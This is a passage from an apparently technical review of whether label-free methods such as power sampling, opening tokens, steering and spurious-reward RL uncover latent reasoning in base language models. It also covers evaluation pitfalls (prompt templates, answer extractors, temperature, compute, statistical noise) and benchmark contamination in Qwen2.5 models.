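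The effect can be much larger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for good openings without labels. They listed the 20 most probable openings of one or two tokens, sampled 16 answers with each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. For Qwen3-14B-Base, this was "Alright" followed by a comma. It raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and from 10.1% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, where a version of the model trained with GRPO scored 26.6%. It lowered accuracy on HumanEval by almost 4 points.

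The opening recovered all of the AIME 2024 gain in one study and about a third of the AIME gain in the other. This could be because Wang and colleagues used a larger model, allowed responses almost four times as long, and compared the opening with a shorter RLVR run on easier problems.

Their search is a form of sharpening, since it favors agreement among answers, but sharpening each token would have had the opposite effect, making "Alright" a less likely first word. On average, Qwen3-14B-Base began with "Alright" about 4% of the time and with "To" about 33% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 would lower the odds of "Alright" relative to "To" from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 5,000. GRPO raised the probability of "Alright" to 58%, so on this choice, at least, training did not amplify what the model already preferred.

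An opening seems to work by leading the model into a kind of text it has learned to write, and the word "okay" has no special effect of its own. For Olmo-3-7B, another model in the study, a blank line followed by "Okay" works as an opening, and "Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the model's later pretraining data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and repeated the training, starting with "Chicken" gave 37.2% on MATH-500 instead of 2.4%. They found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B.

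### Learning when to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result by changing a model's internal activations instead of its tokens. They sort the sentences of a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they learn a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of reasoning when added to its activations. During a test, the base model generates the text. Wherever the trained model would produce a different next token, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add.

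Steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain on GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning. For models trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation), it recovered about 11%. That figure matches the paper's results only if it includes a model trained both ways. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

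The controls support part of this. With random vectors, accuracy fell below the base model's. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery from 77% to 20–28%, so "when" must include which kind of reasoning to use. But Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to predict the trained model's tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what that model learned. The benchmarks are also fairly easy. With the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, recovery was around 90% on GSM8K but only 50–60% on the harder MATH problems.

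### Why easy and hard benchmarks disagree

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* defines a quantity that helps to explain the contrast. Let P be the chance that a text drawn from the power distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of incorrect ones under the same distribution. Differentiating P with respect to α gives

rate of change of P = P × (1 − P) × δ

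Sharpening helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. Correct solutions are often more probable on easy problems, but on a hard problem a familiar wrong approach can be more probable. The correct solution to a hard problem may also be long and full of checks, which lowers its probability further. Even a positive δ has little effect at first if P is tiny.

The results on the hard problems look different under majority voting, which the two studies also report. The table gives percentages for single answers and for a vote among 16 ordinary samples from the untrained model.

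| Starting model | Problems | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Vote of 16 | RLVR, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 37.8 | 40.9 |
| | AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 16.6 |

(Averages over four years in the first row.)

The vote recovers between 39% and 73% of the RLVR gain on the problems where power sampling recovers little or nothing. A large vote is the limit of sharpening answers instead of texts, so the failure on hard problems comes mainly from sharpening texts. However, the vote needs 16 samples for every question. RLVR also improves the vote, to 25.8% in the first row, so training with correct answers still adds something that agreement between samples doesn't.

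Besides difficulty, it also seems to matter whether the reinforcement learning model was trained on the kind of task being tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the power sampler of Guo and colleagues scored 8.5 points higher than GRPO on HumanEval (coding) and 2.5 points higher on GPQA (science), in single runs. That GRPO model was trained only on MATH questions, whereas the other RLVR models in this section were both trained and tested on mathematics.

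## Was the base model measured fairly?

An unfairly low score for the base model makes any method's gain look larger. Published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any further training, range from 0% to 69% because researchers used different prompts, graders and sampling settings. Karan and Du's baseline was 49.6%, which makes power sampling's 74.8% a gain of 25 points. Measured from 69%, the gain would be 6 points. A method that only makes up for a poor prompt, grader or sampling setting can look as if it had uncovered a hidden ability.

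### The prompt template

A template is fixed text that surrounds the question, such as instructions or markers for the user's turn. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave two base models the same problems with different templates, using greedy decoding and at most 3,000 tokens. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
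|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning with each of the three zero-example prompts. Its average over five benchmarks started at 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with the question alone. With suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40%, so the measured gain was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the prompt. They conclude that an unsuitable template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds.

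No single template is fair to every model. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with a template than without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by their answers, so a question without a template would match a format from its training. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the template also significantly affects the scores of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first word matters too, since Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the RLVR gain by starting with "Alright".

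### Correct answers that the grader misses

A program called an answer extractor usually finds the final answer in a model's text. Many extractors accept only an answer inside a LaTeX box, which is typesetting code common in mathematics. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) applied several extractors to the same stored outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The questions were 500 multiple-choice science problems from the ARC-Challenge set.

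| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 |
| In a box or a stated answer (Lyu's extractor) | 9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters anywhere in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The base model often wrote "The correct answer is B" where the trained model put B in a box. Even the 9.8-point gain is too high here, because Lyu's extractor missed some answers that the base model had written out as a full option. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with extractors from public code and 4.0 with Lyu's, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, that share was 77%.

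This fault probably explains little of the mathematics results in earlier sections. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their answers, and the gain from format was close to zero with extractors that read only boxed answers. In the only larger pair Lyu could analyse, with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for about 2% of the multiple-choice gain.

A grader that requires an unusual format can still lower a model's mathematics score. Du and colleagues used a strict grader that accepted an answer only inside a particular wrapper. Their small instruction-tuned model scored 5.0% before reinforcement learning and 17.5% after a short run, while the share of responses with the wrapper rose from 9% to 53%. The score changed much less under a lenient grader that accepted a correct answer in any format.

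### Temperature and unfinished answers

Sampling at a temperature of 1 lowers many base models' scores. Lowering the temperature added 19 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score in Karan and Du's tests, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.0% to 63.1% in tests by Talwar and colleagues. If a comparison sampled the base model at 1 but decoded the trained model greedily, the gain from lower temperature would look like a gain from training.

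Models that have already learned to reason at length can respond differently to temperature. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine such models. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points, and the best scores tended to come at higher temperatures. However, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* found similar results at 0.6 and 1. Using the same temperature for every model may therefore be unfair to some of them.

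A base model may also fail to stop generating text. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 base model that scored 3.9% on MATH-500, with responses averaging about 29,000 tokens. After only 20 steps of fine-tuning on worked solutions, it scored 33.6%. Some of that gain may reflect new mathematical ability, but the model probably learned mainly to end its responses. In Lyu's tests, nearly all responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the 2,048-token limit.

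A higher limit on response length helps models that need the space, but a model stuck in a loop will reach any limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they were complete, so we can't assume that unfinished answers would have been right as often as finished ones. A base model may also answer correctly, then invent another problem and answer that too. An extractor that takes the last boxed answer will then grade the answer to the invented problem.

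### Unequal compute

Some papers give the trained model more attempts than the base model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons of a trained model's pass@k with a base model's pass@1. A model that solves each problem on 20% of tries has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%, so this kind of comparison would show a 47-point gain even if training had changed nothing.

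Power sampling has a similar problem, and best-of-N recovered most of its gain on mathematics when Zhou and colleagues matched the number of tokens.

Comparing a sampler with training is harder because training only has to be done once. Suppose training generates eight answers to each of 12,000 questions, or 96,000 in total, and the sampler needs the equivalent of nine extra answers per question. If we ignore the compute used to update the model, the sampler will have used more compute than training after about 10,700 questions.

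### What remained after rechecking

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven popular papers. Three proposed the confidence rewards described earlier: *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. The other four were *Spurious Rewards* and papers on training with a single example, self-training by majority vote, and VeriFree, a method that trains without a checker.

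Chandak and colleagues found that most of the seven papers reported a score for the untrained model well below the figure from its developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in these other evaluations.

*Spurious Rewards* shows how much a baseline can matter. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including random ones, and reported large gains on MATH-500. Its baseline was 49.4%, according to Graphcore Research's summary, compared with 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. The table recalculates the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote, using the higher baseline.

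| Reward | Reported gain | Implied score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Majority vote | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| One training example | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

The essay's main weakness is that the last column combines scores from two different set-ups. The essay compares published numbers and does not rerun the models. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case more of each gain would remain.

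Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided this problem by running both the starting and trained models themselves, under the same conditions. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero are versions other groups trained by reinforcement learning, and the last row is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
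|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Measured against a fair baseline, reinforcement learning with correct answers still gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, roughly half the gain reported in *Spurious Rewards*. The evidence on AIME is weaker. The paper's text describes the improvements on AIME 2024 as significant, but its table marks none of these three improvements as significant, and almost none of the gain carried over to AIME 2025.

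Gains on models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions often disappeared on retesting. For Open-RS3, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, only one point above the model it was trained from, and Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%. Retesting doesn't always lower scores. When Tu and colleagues retested an NVIDIA model of the same size, it scored 8.7 points lower than reported on one benchmark and 6.4 points higher on another.

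*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same team, acknowledges that baselines differ between papers because models are sensitive to prompts. It reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% without training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar effect but could not fully reproduce its size. The 2026 conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones.

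### How much of a difference is noise?

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 20% and takes a test of 30 problems once. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically falls from the true value, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points

The difference between two such scores on separate sets of problems has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 10-point gain on one year of AIME could easily be chance.

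This error comes partly from random variation between runs and partly from having only 30 problems. Suppose the model solves five of the problems on 80% of tries, four on 50%, and the rest never. Its score will then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, and they recommend at least 30 runs on small benchmarks. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.5 points in this example to 1.4. More runs can't reduce the error from having only 30 problems, which here is 5.8 points if the aim is to predict accuracy on similar problems.

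Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, does not remove the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter model several times on the same hardware, and its AIME 2024 score ranged from 19.3% to 23.0%. On two different set-ups with the same type of GPU, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% and 11.3%. Tiny differences in arithmetic can change one token and then everything after it, much as a new seed would. Switching evaluation software also changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

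A paired test reduces noise by comparing two methods on each problem separately. Let dᵢ be the new method's accuracy on problem i minus the baseline's, each averaged over many runs. The gain is the mean of the dᵢ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of problems.

Suppose the new method is 20 points better on nine problems, 10 points worse on three and unchanged on 18. The mean gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.9. If we treated the two averages as coming from separate sets of problems, the standard error would be about 8 points. Comparing the methods problem by problem reduces the standard error because a hard problem is usually hard for both, so its difficulty cancels in the difference.

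Hochlehnert and colleagues used a paired t-test, which divides the mean gain by its standard error, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to a few large ones. They tested only for improvement, so their tests can't show that training made a model significantly worse.

Success rates on single problems are also uncertain. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend reporting a range of plausible rates instead of pass@k alone. If all rates are equally likely beforehand and a model fails a problem in all eight tries, the 95% range for its success rate on that problem still runs from 0% to 28%.

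### How labels enter label-free methods

Choosing a setting by its test accuracy uses the answer key, whether the setting is α, the prompt or the step at which training stops. Guo and colleagues did this when they chose a threshold, as did Mittal and colleagues when they reported their best checkpoints.

Such choices use very little information. Choosing among eight values of α takes at most three bits, far too few to teach the model a benchmark's answers. But they can determine whether a method works at all. For example, if label-free training improves the model for 200 steps and then collapses, it is useful only to someone who knows when to stop.

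Choosing a setting by its test accuracy also inflates the score. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as in the AIME example, the highest of the ten scores will average about 7 points above the true accuracy. A new run at the same setting would, on average, score at the true accuracy.

Some settings can be chosen without knowing the correct answers. Liu and colleagues picked each model's template by the share of responses that tried to answer the question, whether or not the answer was right. They had GPT-4o-mini judge this, but a program could count finished answers instead. Temperature is harder to choose without labels. Agreement between samples can't be used to find the best value, because it usually rises as the temperature falls. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature separately for each model to get the best performance,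 which makes a comparison fairer but requires labels.

### Does repairing the format count as elicitation?

In one sense, training a model to follow a format does elicit a latent capability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved none of MATH-500 with one template and 69% with no template, which fits the earlier definition. The improvement is also real for users whose software needs a particular format, because a model that can't follow it is useless to them. Training can fix this without anyone having to find the right prompt.

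The objection is that a bad enough prompt can hide almost any ability. Chandak and colleagues distinguish uncovering latent capabilities from simply using a suitable prompt, a good parser and the recommended settings. They argue that if training mainly helps a model handle the evaluation format, it has not produced the new reasoning that the papers claimed. Results from Du and colleagues support this concern. The team altered the untrained model's activations along directions mostly related to formatting, which raised its strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above its score after the short training run. The lenient score changed only modestly.

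Grading the same texts again can settle part of the disagreement. If a better extractor finds the correct answer in a text the base model has already written, the ability was never hidden, and the original score was a measurement error. A new prompt elicits an ability if it leads the model to write a correct solution that it would otherwise rarely write. But a more elaborate method deserves credit only for what it adds to the simplest prompt that works.

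### A fair comparison, step by step

The following protocol tests whether a sampler improves a base model such as Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. It draws on the recommendations of Hochlehnert, Tu and Lyu.

1. **Separate the problems.** Keep all 500 for the final test. Take 200 others from the larger MATH collection for choosing settings.
2. **Tune both sides equally.** Try the bare question, the model's own template and four worked examples, each at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Give the new method the same number of trials. If you choose by accuracy on the 200 problems, report that the comparison used 200 labels.
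3. **Let the model finish.** Raise the token limit until fewer than 2% of responses are incomplete, or report the share if that proves impossible. Stop each response once the model has given its final answer.
4. **Match the compute.** Count the tokens that the new method uses per problem. Spend the same number on ordinary samples, and score them by majority vote and by best-of-N.
5. **Grade every text twice.** Save all outputs and run a strict and a lenient extractor on both methods. Read 50 disagreements without knowing which method produced them.
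6. **Test the difference.** Repeat everything with at least four seeds, average the results for each problem, and calculate the paired standard error.
7. **Repeat on another model family and a newer benchmark.** This also helps to detect memorised answers, the subject of the next section.

The table shows how a reported gain might shrink, using invented scores in percent. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

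| Comparison | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 50.0 | 71.0 | 21.0 |
| Best prompt for each | 60.0 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| Lenient grading for both | 63.0 | 73.0 | 10.0 |
| Best temperature for each | 68.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 |
| Majority vote with equal tokens | 71.5 | 73.0 | 1.5 |

If the differences on individual problems have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error over 500 problems is 1.1 points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.2 points either way. The new method clearly beats a single well-tuned sample by 4.5 points. Its lead over a vote using the same compute could be anything from −0.7 to 3.7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that it is better than voting. With only 30 problems, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and even the 4.5-point gain could be due to chance.

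## Could the hidden ability be a memorised answer?

Even a fair measurement can mislead if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its problems, sometimes with worked solutions, appear in the model's pretraining data. Sharpening is good at bringing out memorised text. If a model has memorised a 300-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about 5%, compared with 2 in 100 trillion for the earlier example with 0.9 per token. Power sampling would therefore strongly favour the memorised text. A majority vote could favour it too, because recalled answers agree with each other. The gain would look like a latent capability but would not carry over to new problems.

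### Completing half a question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination by giving a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question and having it continue with greedy decoding. For example, Qwen2.5-7B continued "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in MATH-500, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed word for word when given the first 60%. LiveMathBench is a set of problems released after the Qwen2.5 models.

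| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models trained on many of the older questions. Whether they also memorised the answers is less certain. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions and reached the right answer for 53.6%. It could have solved the questions it reproduced without remembering their answers, but it solves only about 69% of MATH-500 when given the full questions. At that rate, the questions it reproduced would yield correct answers to only about 38% of MATH-500. The difference suggests some memory of answers, although the reproduced questions may be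 easier than average, and a close paraphrase of the missing text could also be enough to solve a problem.

### Rewards without information

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, is the best-known case in which contamination might explain a gain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using three rewards that a correct answer did nothing to earn:

- **Random:** each response earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss.
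- **Incorrect:** the training set contains only questions on which the model's majority answer is wrong, and a response earns 1 for matching that wrong answer.
- **Format:** a response earns 1 if it puts anything in an answer box.

Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and correct answers raised it by 29.1 (see the previous section). These gains partly reflect a low starting score of 49.4%. Incorrect rewards added 24.1 points and format rewards 13.8, slightly less than the figures Chandak and colleagues quote.

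The effect depended heavily on the model. The general Qwen2.5 models improved with incorrect and format rewards but not reliably with random ones. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with all three. Shao and colleagues also reran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family. They used the original settings without tuning them for each model, so the method may be able to do better.

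### How random rewards can have a direction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward raises a response's probability as often as it lowers it. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. The average effect is therefore zero, unless the algorithm treats increases and decreases differently.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's cap on how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, does this. The model makes several updates on each batch of responses. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual cap of 20%:

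- If R is above 1.2, a positive score no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative score still lowers it.
- If R is below 0.8, a negative score no longer lowers the probability, but a positive score still raises it.
- Between these limits, random pushes cancel on average.

Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities. But a token that started at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull it upward. A token that started at 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024 and can be pulled back down. Over many updates, likely tokens should gain at the expense of unlikely ones, an unintended form of sharpening.

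Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which makes those runs harder to compare.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is not decisive, because random pushes partly cancel while a steady pull accumulates. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the whole correction pulled one way, its total effect would overtake that of the random pushes after about 289 (17²) updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. The paper's experiments are better evidence, because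 accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They propose instead that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They measure the harm by how much of the push that accurate rewards would give to correct responses is lost, which on average is

n × (G − n) / G

where n of the G responses in a group are correct. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct. Random rewards give correct responses no average push at any level of accuracy, so the formula can explain why a strong model suffers little harm but not why it improves.

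### Recall or a habit of writing code?

Clipping could only help a model if its likely behavior is also good behavior. Shao and colleagues identify one such behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and call it code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, the model wrote Python code and then made up the output because it couldn't run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. During training with spurious rewards, the share of responses with code rose above 90%.

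More code can't explain the whole gain. If every response had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points, but starting with the meaningless placeholder text from the previous section raised it by 19. When only responses without Python could earn a reward, format rewards stopped helping, but incorrect rewards worked as well as before on MATH-500. The February 2026 revision of the paper treats code reasoning as a case study and clipping as the main explanation.

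The rival explanation is that training helps the model retrieve memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests this with freshly generated arithmetic, which no model can have memorised. Each problem combines numbers, fractions, squares and cubes in a set number of steps. Exact answers are often long decimals, so the reward gives partial credit for being close:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

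Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model gives 201, the reward is just under 0.5. On problems with five and ten steps, accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its typical reward exceeded the best of 16 tries by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

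The paper concludes that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new to the model, long chains of arithmetic leave little choice of method, unlike competition problems. There may therefore be no better method for random rewards to reinforce.

Newer competition problems allow a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found gains of about 10 points with each of the three spurious rewards and 15 with correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct answers had a clear advantage. Contamination could explain this difference, but so could a habit that helps only on familiar kinds of problem. With 30 questions per contest, some of the difference could also be noise.

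Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the trained model. During training with incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 became easier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to predict, while the text as a whole became harder. In Llama and OLMo2, both the answers and the text became harder to predict. The team traced retrieval of the answers to layers 18 to 20 of the network, and could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

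However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes what they set out to show, since the model could also have improved by using a better method. They also treat Minerva as contaminated because spurious rewards raised accuracy on it so much. Yet when given the first 60% of each Minerva question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of them. This suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the large gain, unless the model remembers the problems in different words. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this small gain to format and latent ability, not memory.

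Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gets the right answer when they change the numbers in a familiar question, which a stored answer can't explain. But the model stops writing code when they retell the question as a different story. It may have memorised kinds of problem along with a way to solve them, which lies somewhere between recall and reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code, so the effect doesn't depend on a habit of writing code.

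*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

The strongest evidence that memorised answers aren't the whole explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They generated new grade-school word problems and trained OLMo-2-7B on them, starting from checkpoints saved at different points in its development. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 500 steps. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused text.

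| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| After 3.9 trillion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Shortly after mid-training began | – | +26.8 |

In the last row, accuracy started at 13.5%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

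Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Random tokens have no answer to recall, so the model must have improved in some more general way.

That improvement may be shallow. The instruction also required the model to end with its answer on a specially marked line, and learning to do this reliably could raise the score a lot. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may only have learned a better way of choosing its output. Picking the best of 32 runs also requires an answer key, even though the rewards do not. But when they trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, the mid-training checkpoint gained more. With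 one set of responses it gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the other checkpoint, and with the second set it gained 4.5, compared with 0.6. So the effect depends on what the model has already learned, as well as on the responses it produces.

### Which label-free results depend on Qwen2.5?

Gains by Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 could come from memorised answers, a poor prompt or a real ability. The table uses results from earlier sections to show where else some of the main findings hold.

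| Finding | Main evidence | Other model families | Later contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling beats ordinary sampling | Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: +3.5 points on MATH-500 | AIME 2025: +4.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, −3.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Training on majority votes raises accuracy | Qwen2.5, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: +15.1 on MATH-500, but reruns on other families often failed | Early gains for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a mix that included AIME 2025 |
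| Base models catch up with RLVR at large k | Qwen2.5, several mathematics sets | Llama-3.1-8B: same pattern | Qwen3-4B-Base: same pattern on AIME 2022–2025 |
| A good first word unlocks reasoning | Qwen3-14B-Base, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | Works for Olmo-3-7B, not for Llama-3.1-8B | – |

Power sampling and majority-vote training have some support from models other than Qwen, but their largest gains come from the models and benchmarks with the clearest signs of contamination. Testing on more problems from the same source doesn't solve the contamination problem. Trained bias vectors worked well on 4,500 additional MATH problems, but these come from the same public collection as MATH-500, and Qwen2.5 has probably seen many of them too.

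Using newer Qwen models doesn't avoid contamination either. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of it in Qwen3-8B, and the Qwen3 models came out after AIME 2025, so that contest is a less certain test for them than for Qwen2.5. Memorisation could also inflate a base model's score at large k, since recalling an answer once in 500 tries counts as solving the problem.

Memorisation is much less of a concern for some results. Internal Coherence Maximization worked with Llama and Claude models, although its benchmarks are public too. In label-free training, He and colleagues found that accuracy eventually collapsed, and memorised answers would tend to hide such a loss rather than cause it.

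None of the headline gains from label-free methods in mathematics was measured on freshly generated problems. A direct test for memorisation would be to run power sampling and majority-vote training on MATH-500 questions with their numbers changed and their answers recomputed. The gains should mostly disappear if they came from stored answers, and largely remain if they came from the model choosing better ways to solve the problems.
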